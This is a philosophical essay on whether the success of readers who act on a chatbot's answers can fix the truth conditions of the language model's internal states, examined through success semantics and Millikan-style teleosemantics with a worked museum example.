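# Whether readers' success in acting on a language model's answers can give the model's states truth conditions

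## The question and the theories behind it

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. People put questions to chatbots built on these models, act on the answers, and succeed or fail. Philosophers of mind have long asked how a physical state, such as a pattern of firing in a brain, can be about something outside itself and so be true or false. They now ask the same about the states inside language models. Two theories, success semantics and consumer-based teleosemantics, tie what a state is about to the success of the actions it guides. Philosophers developed both theories for animals and people, who act on their own states. When a chatbot answers a question, the reader is usually the one who acts, so it is an open question whether readers' success can settle what the model's states are about, or only what the readers' own beliefs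 are about.

Ana asks a chatbot whether a museum is open on Mondays. The chatbot says it is, Ana believes the answer, and on Monday she goes. Three things in this example might be true or false: Ana's belief that the museum is open on Mondays (*b*), the sentence on her screen (*s*), and the model's internal state (*m*), meaning the pattern of activity that led to that sentence and not to its opposite.

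Hardly anyone doubts that Ana's belief *b* can be true or false. She wants to see the museum and plans her Monday around *b*, and if she finds the door locked, *b* was false.

Whether the sentence *s* has truth conditions is more contested. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a family of views on which a model's sentences inherit their meaning from the human writing it learned from, even if the model lacks whatever gives people's thoughts their meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the opposite view and grants such sentences only an "ersatz" meaning. A reader can understand *s* by the conventions of English, but it does not follow that whatever produced *s* understands it that way. Another version of the paper, *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, allows that readers can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge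 from such sentences. If that is right, *b* could be true while *s*, strictly speaking, is neither true nor false.

The internal state *m* may be about nothing, or about something other than the museum. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that the states of a model trained only to predict text represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later training makes them represent human beliefs instead. Suppose the museum stopped opening on Mondays last week and nobody outside it has noticed. Then *b* and *s* are false, and *m* is false too if it is about the museum. But if *m* is about what people believe about the museum, it is true.

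### Truth conditions and error

A truth condition is the way the world must be for a belief, sentence or internal state to be true. The truth condition of *b* is that the museum is open on Mondays. The content of a state or sentence is how it represents the world as being, and here its truth condition gives its content.

Any theory of content has to allow for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) shows how easily a crude causal theory, on which a mental state represents whatever always causes it, can fail to do so. Suppose Joan has a belief that cats usually cause, and one evening a small fox causes it. We want to count her as mistaken. But foxes are now among the causes of the belief, so on this theory its content must be that there is a cat or a small fox, which makes the belief true. The theory would treat any other apparent mistake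 the same way, including mistakes involving *m*. If an out-of-date web page can cause *m* as readily as a museum that really opens on Mondays, the content of *m* would be that the museum is open or that some old page lists it as open, and *m* could hardly ever be false.

Chatbots make errors that a theory has to account for. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1635* (2026) records press reports of a couple who used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike on Mount Misen in Japan. The chatbot reportedly told them the last ropeway was at 5:30 p.m., but the service had already closed when they reached the summit, leaving them stranded. An adequate theory has to count the couple's belief as a false belief about the ropeway, not a true belief about something else. If the theory also gives content to the state inside ChatGPT that led to the answer, it has to explain how that state could be false too.

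### Success semantics

Success semantics is the theory that a belief's truth condition is the condition under which actions based on it succeed. The idea comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey's half of *Facts and Propositions* (1927), his symposium with Moore. Ramsey imagined a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Avoiding the caterpillars spares the chicken an illness if they are poisonous, but only loses it a meal if they are harmless. So its actions are "useful if, and only if, the caterpillars were actually poisonous", and Ramsey suggested that in this simple sense the chicken believes they are poisonous. In general, if *p* is the necessary and sufficient condition for some actions to be useful, those actions might count as a belief that *p*, which is true if *p*. Such a belief can be false, because the chicken may avoid caterpillars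 that are harmless.

The same reasoning gives a truth condition for *b*. Ana's trip succeeds if the museum is open on Monday and fails if it is closed, so *b* is true if the museum is open. Ramsey might have hesitated at this step, because after describing the chicken he gave a different account of beliefs that people express in words, which were his real subject. J. T. Whyte later extended the principle to all beliefs. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, sides with critics of that extension and keeps a version of the principle only for the mental states that immediately precede action.

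### Consumer-based teleosemantics

Teleosemantics explains content in terms of function, in the sense that biologists use for organs. On the usual account, an organ's function is what past selection favoured it for doing. An organ keeps its function even when it fails, so a damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed consumer-based teleosemantics, which distinguishes the producer, the system that makes a representation, from the consumer, the system that uses it. The representation's content is what must hold for the consumer to perform its function in the normal way, which is how consumers of that kind worked on the past occasions that explain why they survived or spread. In one of Millikan's examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and the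 beavers nearby dive for cover. Diving helps them if there is danger and otherwise wastes their energy, so the splash means that there is danger at that place and time. In a frog, the producer and consumer are inside one body. The visual system sends a signal and the prey-catching system shoots out the tongue. The prey-catching system has the function of feeding the frog, and it normally does so only when the signal coincides with food. On Millikan's theory, the signal therefore means that there is frog food there, although anything small, dark and moving will set it off.

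The beavers are the closer parallel to a chatbot and its reader, because one animal makes the signal and another acts on it. But Millikan also requires that natural selection or learning has fitted the producer and consumer to work together, whereas Ramsey's formula covers only what an action needs to be useful. Whether chatbots and their readers meet this requirement depends on their selection history, the past process that kept or strengthened a state because of its effects. Millikan has also rejected the common reading of the theory on which the consumer alone determines content. So a complete account of what Ana does with an answer might still omit something the theory requires of the model.

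### What happens inside the model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Developers set the weights by training the network. In pre-training, as Millière and Buckner describe it, the network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. Given "To be or not to", it should assign a high probability to "be". An algorithm adjusts the weights over millions or billions of examples to reduce the errors. The pre-trained model is good at continuing a text but unreliable at following instructions or holding a conversation.

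Post-training turns this network into a chatbot. Developers train it further on example questions and answers, and then on feedback about whole answers, such as people's rankings of which are more helpful or honest. This feedback matters to the question about content because it can be about whether an answer is accurate, which depends on the world as well as on the words.

In an ordinary chatbot the weights then stay fixed during a conversation, while the activations, the numbers that the units compute and pass on as the network processes a text, change. The state *m* is a pattern of activation that arises as the network processes Ana's question. It has to affect the answer, so a pattern that one could alter without changing the answer would not be *m*. A pattern of the same type can recur when someone else asks about the museum, because the same weights produce it. Ana's visit to the museum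 on Monday doesn't change those weights, so her success can affect the model only if information about it is used in a later round of training.

### Why readers' success might matter

A program that has processed only text seems ill-equipped to have states about things in the world, such as museums. Williams (2025) notes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that many language models have no direct contact with anything but language, since their inputs, outputs and training data consist solely of text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) trace the worry to Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined trying to learn Chinese using just a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each entry would lead only to other entries, never to the things the words refer to.

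In a later blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can get out of this circle. People who live in the world wrote the text, so it carries second-hand information about the world. Post-training for factual accuracy can then preserve internal states because they carry that information. On their view, a state can have content even if the model has no mind and understands nothing.

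Other writers are less sure that training on text connects a model's states to the world. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) questions whether pre-training gives a model a function directed at the world, since the task concerns only the probabilities of words. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies Millikan's kind of theory to one method of turning words into lists of numbers, and concludes that those lists describe the contexts in which the words appear. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes five standard positions, which differ partly over which systems have a semantics, text-trained models or feedback-trained chatbots.

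Readers give a chatbot a further link to the world. Ramsey's chicken suffers for its own mistakes, but much of the success and failure that follows from a chatbot's answers falls to its readers. Ana, for example, travels to the museum herself and may find the door locked, so whether her trip succeeds depends on the museum itself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea for the idea that a system with no evolutionary past can acquire content once it interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and settles into patterns of success and failure.

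According to the reader-success principle, the truth condition of a model's state is whatever guarantees the success of readers who act on the answers that state causes. If the principle is correct, *m* is true just when the museum is open on Mondays, so it has the same truth condition as *b*. If the principle is mistaken, Ana's success may show what she believes without settling the content of *m*.

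Some models now act for themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to systems that combine a language model with document retrieval, external memory and code execution, and that sometimes act in a computer environment or in the physical world. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also treats tools and retrieval as common parts of current products. Robot-control models such as Google's Gemini Robotics are trained on movements as well as words, and this training can preserve an internal state because it helps the robot act successfully. If a system bought Ana's ticket itself, it would have its own successes and failures, which a theory of content could appeal to directly. This report is about cases where a human acts on the model's answer, even if the chatbot looks up the museum's website before answering, as long as it leaves the trip to Ana.

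Judging whether the principle holds for a given model starts with deriving a truth condition from Ana's success and checking the derivation. The next step is to work out who uses *s* and who uses *m*, since Ana reads *s* and never encounters *m*. The ordinary meaning of the words in *s* may explain her success without reference to *m*. If it does not, one has to examine the training history to find out whether earlier readers' success shaped the model and which condition the feedback selected for. Experiments can test whether readers' success depends on *m*. Even if it does, one still has to decide whether content that depends on users belongs to the model.

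## Deriving a truth condition from a reader's successful action

Ramsey's remark about the chicken covers one belief and one kind of action. J. T. Whyte generalized it in 1990. According to his principle, which Nanay quotes, a belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees that any action caused by the belief together with a desire will fulfil that desire. An action succeeds, in this sense, when it fulfils the desire that helped cause it.

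The word "any" matters because what counts as success changes with what the person wants. The truth condition is whatever has to hold in the world each time for the action to succeed. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, add that the relevant actions include those a belief would lead to as well as those it does. So we can ask what Ana would do about the museum if she wanted other things. To keep the example simple, take *b* to be about the coming Monday.

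| What Ana wants | What *b* leads her to do | What has to hold for her to get it |
|---|---|---|
| To see the paintings | She takes the tram to the museum on Monday | The museum is open on Monday, the trams run, and the paintings are on display |
| To recover a scarf she left there | She phones the front desk on Monday | The museum is open on Monday, the desk answers, and someone has handed the scarf in |
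| To win a bet with her brother | She bets him that the museum will be open on Monday | The museum is open on Monday, and her brother pays up |

The trams don't affect the phone call, and the scarf doesn't affect the bet. The only condition in all three rows is that the museum is open on Monday, so that is the truth condition of *b*.

An action can also succeed by luck. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, imagines someone who wrongly thinks the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. Whyte answers that a false belief may lead one action to succeed, but not every action it could produce. If the museum is closed on Monday, a friendly cleaner might still let Ana in to see the paintings, but she would lose her bet.

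The principle applies only to full beliefs, which a person is ready to judge true without qualification. Dokic and Engel use an example from Whyte to show why. Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not may stay at home to avoid a wet picnic. Staying at home keeps him dry whether or not it rains, so its success is no evidence of what his half-belief is about. The same is true of a reader who half trusts a chatbot. If Ana were unsure of its answer and arranged to meet a friend at a café opposite the museum, she would have a pleasant morning whether or not the answer was true.

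### False beliefs and unknown obstacles

Ana may be right about Monday but wrong about where the museum is. If she takes the tram to the wrong side of the river, the trip fails even though *b* is true. Simon Blackburn raised this objection to success semantics in 2005. He argued that however well someone grasps a fact, "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head" may misdirect what she does.

Whyte's principle can meet this objection because it begins with whole sets of beliefs. In an example from Shojaeenejad's *Success Semantics: Motivations, Problems, and Solutions* (2017), someone wants bread and believes that a nearby store is a bakery, that it is open at this hour, that bread costs about three dollars and that he has three dollars. The conditions under which his walk to the store succeeds give the truth condition of all these beliefs taken together. On another day he wants a bread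 recipe, and the belief that the store is a bakery combines with beliefs about a friend who works there. The two sets of conditions have in common that the store is a bakery. Shojaeenejad concludes that Blackburn's objection does not apply to Whyte's view, which does not require the truth of any single belief to guarantee success.

Nanay compares the method to solving simultaneous equations. Let *X* be the unknown truth condition of *b*. *X* must guarantee that Ana's trip succeeds if her beliefs about the trams and the paintings are true. It must also guarantee that the phone call succeeds if her beliefs about the desk and the scarf are true, and that the bet succeeds if she is right that her brother pays his debts. The weakest *X* that meets all three requirements is that the museum is open on Monday.

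Robert Brandom's objection in *Unsuccessful Semantics* (1994) is harder to answer. He argued that "ignorance is no less a threat than error" to an action's success. Even if every belief Ana acts on is true, a fire alarm may empty the building as she arrives. She had no belief about the alarm, so no false belief seems to explain her failure.

Whyte replied that Ana did have a false belief. On his view, people act only if they believe that nothing will get in their way. In his 1997 answer to Brandom, he gave each action its own belief of this kind. Ana's would be that if the museum is open, the trams are running and the paintings are on display, then taking the tram will let her see them. The fire alarm makes that belief false, so her failure again follows from a false belief.

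Nanay asks what these "no-impediment" beliefs are supposed to be. Ana can set off for the museum without believing that nothing will stop her, as long as she doesn't believe that something will. People also attempt things that they think may fail, and the truth of "this might work" doesn't guarantee success. So defining no-impediment beliefs as the beliefs people need in order to act doesn't supply the guarantee. If they are instead defined as whatever beliefs complete the guarantee, then the truth of all Ana's beliefs guarantees her success by definition, and we learn nothing from the guarantee about what *b* represents. Brandom had made a similar charge of triviality.

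González de Prado Salas agrees with Whyte that the charge is too hasty. Even if the guarantee is trivial for each action on its own, comparing different actions can still be informative, as it was in the table. But he thinks Whyte partly misunderstood Brandom, and he finds a different fault in the comparison. Someone who believes that the water in a pot is boiling might use it to cook pasta or to calibrate a thermometer to 100°C. Rotten pasta would spoil only the cooking and too much salt in the water would spoil only the calibration, so comparing the two actions removes both obstacles. Very low air pressure or someone knocking over the pot would spoil both actions, so these obstacles remain. Comparing more actions removes some of the shared obstacles, but a person's dispositions to act are limited and may never remove them all.

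The same thing can happen to Ana. Suppose she uses one phone to pay her tram fare, call the museum and message her brother. Her three actions then share a second condition, that the phone works, and the method would wrongly include it in the truth condition of *b*. If she also made a bet in person, her actions would no longer all depend on the phone, though they might still share some other condition.

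Dokic and Engel defend the guarantee by appealing to implicit beliefs, which a person need not have formed but would be justified in forming. If Ana sees the paintings, her visit puts her in a position to know that no alarm emptied the building. Replying to an earlier book by Dokic and Engel, González de Prado Salas objects that this appeal works only for actions that succeed. In Brandom's cases the actions fail, and a failed visit gives Ana no reason to believe that there were no obstacles.

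So the strict guarantee is difficult to defend. Shojaeenejad keeps Whyte's comparison across many actions but replaces the guarantee with Nanay's claim that an action is more likely to succeed if the beliefs behind it are true. That fits Ana's case reasonably well. Alarms sometimes go off, but people who are right about the opening hours and the way to the museum see the paintings more often than people who are wrong. The leftover conditions are still a problem for anyone who wants an exact theory of content, and they would be just as much of a problem if the method were applied to *m*.

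### Nanay's narrower theory

Nanay himself applies the claim about probability only to the mental states that immediately precede action, which he calls pragmatic representations. When someone reaches for an apple, one such state represents the apple's location, size and weight. If it is correct, the person is more likely to grasp the apple, whatever their other mental states. By contrast, a true belief that there are cookies in the cupboard helps only if the person also has suitable other beliefs. *b* is like the belief about the cookies, since an open museum does little for Ana if she goes to the wrong address.

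Nanay argues that pragmatic representations are not beliefs. He describes people throwing a basketball while wearing goggles that shift everything they see to the left. They miss at first and then learn to hit the basket, and when they take the goggles off they miss again until they relearn the throw. He argues that their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same during this relearning, so some other state that guides the throw must change. Such states represent rather little. For example, Archibald Leach was the real name of the actor Cary Grant. A woman would need the same guiding state whether she wanted to slap Leach or Grant, and that state would represent where the face is but not whose it is.

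In Ana's case, Nanay's theory covers the state that guides her hand to the museum's door handle. That state represents the handle's position but not the museum's opening hours, so the theory gives *b* no truth condition. It gives *m* none either, because *m* can affect Ana's movements only after the model produces the sentence and Ana reads it, believes it and makes a plan.

Nanay presents the restriction as a return to Ramsey, but Foxall and Pinheiro (2022), in *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations*, find it unclear whether Ramsey would have denied that success could give content to beliefs expressed in words. They also argue that psychologists can establish what a pragmatic representation represents only through people's reports of their beliefs, so scientists cannot do without beliefs. Nanay could accept this point about evidence and still hold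 that success fixes the content only of pragmatic representations.

If Nanay is right, Ana's success cannot give *m* a truth condition by this method. The proposal could work only on the wider theory, so the rest of the test assumes that Whyte's method works for beliefs.

### Putting the model's state in the believer's place

The reader-success principle is Whyte's principle with the model's state *m* in place of the belief and readers' desires in place of the believer's. The truth condition of *m* is then the condition that guarantees that, whenever a reader's desire and the answer caused by *m* together lead the reader to act, the action fulfils that desire. None of the philosophers named so far defends this principle, which is formulated here for testing. Anyone who prefers Shojaeenejad's weaker version can replace "guarantees" with "makes it more likely".

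If Ana is the only reader, the principle gives *m* the same truth condition as *b*, because all three of her actions require the museum to be open on Monday. It also allows *m* to be false, since the model may produce the answer when the museum is closed.

The substitution also avoids a difficulty for Whyte. He explains what beliefs represent in terms of the fulfilment of desires, but desires have content too, and if they got it from beliefs, the explanation would be circular. According to Shojaeenejad, Whyte tried to escape the circle in 1991 by starting from simple desires, whose content is whatever makes them go away while reinforcing the behaviour that led there. A good imitation of chocolate could do that for a desire for real chocolate, so Shojaeenejad starts instead from desires for experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste. The reader-success principle needs no such account, because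 it can take for granted that Ana wants to see the paintings. But *m* would then get its content from other people's desires, whether or not the model has any aims of its own.

In Whyte's principle, the belief and the desire belong to the same person and combine directly to produce the action. In the new principle, *m* can affect Ana's action only through a sentence that she has to interpret and decide whether to believe. Other readers may interpret the same sentence differently or refuse to believe it.

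### Three readers of one answer

Suppose Ana's flatmates, Ben and Carla, read the chatbot's answer over her shoulder. All three see the same sentence *s*, which a single occurrence of *m* produced.

Ana trusts the answer. She goes to the museum on Monday and gets what she wants if it is open.

Ben thinks this chatbot is nearly always wrong about opening hours, so when he reads its answer that the museum is open on Monday, he concludes that it is closed. He wants to sketch the front of the building with no visitors on the steps, so he goes there on Monday. He also bets Ana that she will find the doors locked. The success of both actions depends on the museum being closed.

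Carla reads too quickly and takes "Monday" for "Sunday". She goes on Sunday and sees the paintings if the museum is open then.

Whyte's method gives the right result for each reader's own belief. Ana's belief is true if the museum is open on Monday, Ben's if it is closed on Monday, and Carla's if it is open on Sunday.

The reader-success principle has to assign all these conditions to *m*: that the museum is open on Monday, from Ana's actions; that it is closed on Monday, from Ben's; and that it is open on Sunday, from Carla's. The museum cannot be both open and closed on Monday, so if the truth of *m* had to guarantee success for all three readers, *m* could never be true, even when Ana's visit succeeded. One could look instead for a condition that all three readers' actions share, as with Ana's three desires, but they share no condition about whether the museum is open on Monday. Or one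 could give *m* a separate truth condition for each reader. Then if the museum is open on Monday, *m* is true for Ana and false for Ben, and there is no answer to whether the model got the opening hours right.

Ben acts on the answer even though he does the opposite of what it suggests, because his trip depends on it as much as Ana's does. If the chatbot had answered that the museum was closed, he would have expected crowds on the steps and stayed at home. A defender who objects that Ben does not act on the answer would have to define "acting on an answer" as believing the sentence, and the principle would then rely on the meaning of *s*.

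The reply to Blackburn suggests a better defence. Ben acts partly on the belief that when this chatbot calls a museum open, the museum is closed. Perhaps we should treat that belief as we treated Ana's beliefs about the trams, and ask what *m* contributes given that belief. Ben is then no longer a counterexample, but *m* contributes nothing. If his belief is true, the words on the screen are enough to ensure that the museum is closed, whatever truth condition we give *m*. The same reasoning applies to Ana if she believes that when the chatbot calls a museum open, it is open. If her belief is true, the words on the screen ensure that the museum is open, so her success no longer supports any particular truth condition for *m*.

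The defence might still work if Ana has no opinion about the chatbot and simply believes what she reads. Nanay's point about impediments makes this plausible. Someone can act without believing that nothing will go wrong, and Ana might likewise accept an answer without first believing that its source is reliable. The principle would then have to cover readers like Ana but not readers like Ben.

Blackburn's own version of success semantics does a little better with all three readers. As González de Prado Salas describes it, part of a representation refers to a thing if, when actions that rely on the representation succeed, they typically do so at least partly because of something about that thing. Ana, Ben and Carla would all owe their success to something about the museum, which gives some reason to think that *m* is about the museum. But we also need to know whether *m* represents the museum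 as open or as closed, and the readers' successes support different answers. If a reader took "the museum" to be a different museum, even the case that *m* is about this one would be weaker.

### Which readers are normal?

The obvious repair is to count only normal readers. Ana seems normal, while Ben is unusually suspicious and Carla has made a mistake. If we count only Ana and readers like her, *m* is true if and only if the museum is open on Monday. The repair depends on what "normal" means.

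It might mean the most common kind of reader. Suppose most people who ask about a museum understand the answer and believe it, but after some bad press most of them start treating chatbots as Ben does. On this definition, the truth condition of *m* would switch from the museum's being open to its being closed, although neither the model nor the museum had changed. González de Prado Salas has a similar worry about Blackburn's appeal to "typical" success. He argues that typical successes can't just be the most frequent ones, and that it is unclear how else to identify them without assuming the content that the theory is meant to explain.

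Alternatively, we might define a normal reader as one who understands the sentence and believes it. This definition includes Ana and excludes Ben and Carla, for the right reasons. But Carla counts as misunderstanding *s* only because *s* means that the museum is open on Monday and she took it to mean something else. So we need the truth condition of *s* before we can tell which readers are normal. Once we have it, we can assign it to *m* directly, and it no longer matters whether any reader succeeds.

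A useful definition of normal use must exclude Ben even if most readers are like him, and must do so without relying on what *s* means. One candidate, from teleosemantics, defines normal use as the kind of use that explains why such answers, or the states that produced them, persisted. Dokic and Engel point out that what is normal in Millikan's sense need not be common.

Dokic and Engel see no need to limit Ramsey's principle to normal circumstances when applying it to people, because they think successful action already puts a person in a position to know that nothing stood in the way. That argument doesn't carry over to *m*. When the trip succeeds, Ana walks through the museum door and is in a position to know that it was open, but the model's weights don't change. So if "normal" is defined by function, the definition has to draw on what happened before Ana asked, including how earlier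 readers used such answers and whether their success helped to shape the model.

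## Deciding who uses what: the sentence, the internal state and the belief

Consumer-based teleosemantics defines normal use by function, and function by history. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, points out that a thing need not perform its function often. People blink whenever something comes close to the eye, and most of these blinks keep nothing out, but the few that do explain why we have the reflex. So even if most readers came to use chatbots' answers as Ben does, that would not by itself make his use normal.

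### Millikan's account in steps

To apply Millikan's account to a signal such as the beaver's splash, we identify its producer and consumer, find the consumer's function, and ask how the signal had to match the world when earlier consumers performed that function in the normal way.

The same steps apply to a belief. If Millikan believes that there is an umbrella in the hall closet, the consumer of her belief is whatever in her makes decisions and guides action. The belief can help keep her dry only if there is an umbrella in the closet, and the same condition has to hold if she uses the belief to work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. This resembles the comparison of Ana's trip, phone call and bet. But Whyte's condition has to guarantee the success of every action the belief could cause, whereas Millikan's has to explain how the consumer has performed its function in the past.

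Conditions that several actions share, such as Ana's phone working, are also less of a problem for Millikan's account. A frog needs oxygen and gravity to catch its food, yet its signal doesn't mean that there is oxygen. According to several interpreters cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan can count only conditions specific to the signal as part of its meaning, and the frog needs oxygen whether or not the signal occurs. Ana likewise needs a working phone whether the chatbot answers that the museum is open or closed, so the answer doesn't mean that her phone works.

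A signal must also belong to a family of signals that vary systematically with the world. When a honeybee dances to tell other bees about nectar, the direction and length of its waggle run vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. Replacing "Mondays" in *s* with "Tuesdays" changes the sentence's truth condition to match. For *m* to qualify, the model's states for other days and museums would have to vary just as systematically.

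Perhaps nobody has asked about this museum before, and *m* is a new state. Millikan allows new states to have functions. A chameleon's skin may take on a colouring that no chameleon has had before, and the colouring still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produced it has that function. *In Defense of Proper Functions* adds that a producer working in abnormal conditions may make something that cannot perform its function. So *m* could have a function and fail to perform it, even though it is new. Whether it has one depends on whether the parts of the model that produce and use such states have functions.

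### The alarm calls of vervet monkeys

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The leopard call makes them run into trees, the eagle call makes them look up, and the snake call makes them look down. Papineau (2016) argues in *Teleosemantics* that these responses determine what the calls mean. Looking up helps a monkey survive if there is an eagle about, so the eagle call means that there is an eagle. It would still mean this if the callers were so nervous that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of their eagle calls, because looking up has saved monkeys only when there was an eagle.

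In Papineau's general version of the rule, a consumer whose function is to achieve an end *E* responds to a representation *R* with some behaviour *B*. *R* then represents the condition *C* that ensures that *B* leads to *E*. For the eagle call, *B* is looking up, *E* is survival and *C* is the presence of an eagle.

If *s* is like the eagle call, Ana is like the monkey that hears it, and what she does with *s* gives us reason to think that *s* is about the museum. It is harder to say what *m* is about. Papineau supposes that the monkeys also have brain states for leopards, eagles and snakes, which their visual systems produce and their motor systems use. A monkey that saw an eagle and never called would still have such a state, and the state would be about eagles because it helps the monkey save itself. So the hearers' behaviour can determine what an alarm call means without determining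 the content of the brain state behind it. In an ordinary chatbot, *m* only affects the words that come out, so it has no use like that of the monkey's brain state, and we can't assume that Ana's behaviour determines its content.

### The chain from *m* to Ana's trip

A language model's units form layers, and each layer passes its activations to the next. Ana's trip depends on a chain of events from these layers to her decision to go.

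| Representation | Producer | Consumer | What the consumer does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* | The model's earlier layers | The model's later layers | They produce *s* |
| *s* | The model's later layers | Ana's understanding of English | It leads her to form *b* |
| *b* | Ana's understanding of English | Ana's decision-making | It sends her to the museum on Monday |

Experiments can show how later layers use a state. Williams describes work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions such as what the capital of Poland is. At certain layers, the model added a particular list of numbers to its activations, and it then answered "Warsaw". Without this addition it would have answered "Poland". The experimenters then added the same list while the model processed other prompts that would have led it to name a country. Sometimes it named that country's capital instead, and often the capital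 only became a more likely answer. In 37 per cent of cases nothing changed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends this kind of analysis to find out which parts of a model use a state, since on Shea's theory the state's content depends partly on those parts.

Ana therefore uses *s* and *b* but never *m*, so her success can bear on the content of *m* only through the later layers.

### Which consumer fixes the content of *m*?

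One answer is that only the next consumer matters. The later layers use *m* to choose words, so *m* would be about the upcoming words. An advantage of this answer is that it relies only on the consumer that *m* directly affects. It also fits how models learn. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a model ultimately sorts its inputs in whatever way best supports its outputs, because the goal of producing the correct output guides all of its learning.

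But a state can help to produce something without being about that thing. In Papineau's example, one mechanism in the visual system detects edges, and another uses its signals to build representations of whole objects. The signals are about edges, not about the representations built from them, because the second mechanism treats them in ways that suit edges. Similarly, the later layers may turn *m* into words although *m* is not about words. To find out what *m* is about, we need to know what has to be true for those words to be the right ones.

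Alternatively, the whole chain might count, including Ana. She sees the paintings if the museum is open, so *m* would be about the museum. Millikan describes a similar chain in bees. There is evidence that a bee has a mental map of its surroundings, and that watching a dance leads it to mark the nectar's location on this map. The dance then affects the bee's flight only through the mark, but Millikan still takes the dance to represent where the nectar is. An extra link between a signal and an action need not prevent the signal from being about the world.

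It is hard to know where the whole chain should stop. If Ana has lunch in the museum café, the chain continues to the café's takings and the cook's wages. Papineau uses specific functions to limit such chains. The heart helps to supply the body with oxygen, but its specific function is to pump blood, and a heart that pumps well performs that function even if the lungs have failed. By this standard, the later layers have performed their function once they produce a suitable answer, even if Ana then misses her tram. Her seeing the paintings is not their specific function, though it may help to explain what makes an answer suitable.

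Millikan's theory may also give a state content too remote from anything the state responds to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Pietroski's objection, which uses imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. The climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents that there are fewer snorf this way. Pietroski finds this implausible, since the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would readily join a crowd of them around a red flag.

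One could similarly object that *m* responds to text, which may be out of date, and not to museums. Millikan replies that what a state represents can differ from what causes it, and any theory that allows for error has to accept some such difference. In answer to another objection, she adds that the producer must be sensitive to something that carries information about the condition represented. The model might meet this requirement, because published opening hours usually carry information about when a museum is open.

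Shea's approach starts with the task of the whole system. As Williams explains it, a match between internal states and things in the world matters to content only if it helps to explain the system's success. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match the distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy, but this match doesn't help to explain how the frog succeeds, so the brain doesn't represent the asteroids. On this approach, if the chatbot's task is to answer questions correctly, *m* can be about the museum even though the later layers produce only words.

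This answer avoids picking one consumer, but it requires a description of the task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that few people have heard the news. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict the next word, because most people would still write "Warsaw". That output doesn't show which task the model is performing, so Williams follows Shea in looking to the processes that made the model's behaviour stable.

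It may also be unclear what counts as the whole system. Cappelen and Dever (2021) point out in *Making AI Intelligible* that programs divide into smaller programs and combine into larger ones more easily than people do. The system could be the chatbot alone, or the chatbot and Ana together. It would be odd to settle this by asking which choice gives *m* the content we expected.

### The condition for passing content back

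To apply Papineau's rule, let *R* be *m*, let the later layers be its consumer, and let *B* be their production of *s*. The truth condition *C* is then whatever ensures that producing *s* achieves the later layers' end, *E*, so we can't find *C* until we know *E*.

Suppose *E* is to match what people would probably write. Producing *s* achieves this end if people would write that the museum is open, whether or not it is. Given this end, *m* is about what people write.

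Now suppose that *E* is to produce answers that help readers succeed. Producing *s* leads Ana to believe *b*, and *b* leads her to go to the museum on Monday. If it is open, she sees the paintings. *C* is therefore that the museum is open on Monday, and *m* has the same truth condition as *b*.

So content passes back from readers to *m* only if the later layers have the function of producing answers that help readers succeed. The layers' history also determines which readers count as normal. Ben's way of using an answer would matter only if earlier readers had succeeded by reversing answers like it, and their success had helped explain why the model gives such answers. The same goes for Carla's misreading. We can therefore exclude both readers without first assuming what *s* means, as the reader-success principle requires.

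Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, describe a simpler device with a similar arrangement. In a car with automatic headlights, a process tracks the light outside and sends a signal that switches the headlights on when it gets dark. The headlights use this signal and the driver doesn't. But the headlights' function is to make the road visible to the driver, so the driver's needs bear on what the signal is supposed to track. The headlights had this function before anyone drove the car, so it doesn't come from a driver seeing the road well tonight.

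Ana's success can't give the later layers their function either, and neither can the success of many more readers if none of them affects the model. Mann and Pain mention Polaris, whose position in the sky corresponds to north for reasons that have nothing to do with biological function. Sailors can steer by Polaris for centuries and have true beliefs about where north is, but their success didn't put the star there or keep it there, so it gives the star no function and no truth condition. Similarly, if a model's weights never change after its release, the success of people who use it after that gives *m* no function and no truth condition.

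Something that has a function can also be useful in ways that are not its function. Papineau imagines an insect whose camouflage delights a child, and the child's laughter scares off a bird that would have eaten the insect. The camouflage has saved the insect, but not by hiding it, which is its function. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text may help Ana see the paintings. It may even help many readers, since people often write what is true, but helping them would still not be its function.

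A truth condition about the museum could also come from something other than readers' success. Suppose developers trained a model to give answers that fact-checkers had confirmed. The later layers could then have the function of producing true answers, even if nobody had ever acted on one. In that case *m* could be about the museum, but its content would not come from readers' success.

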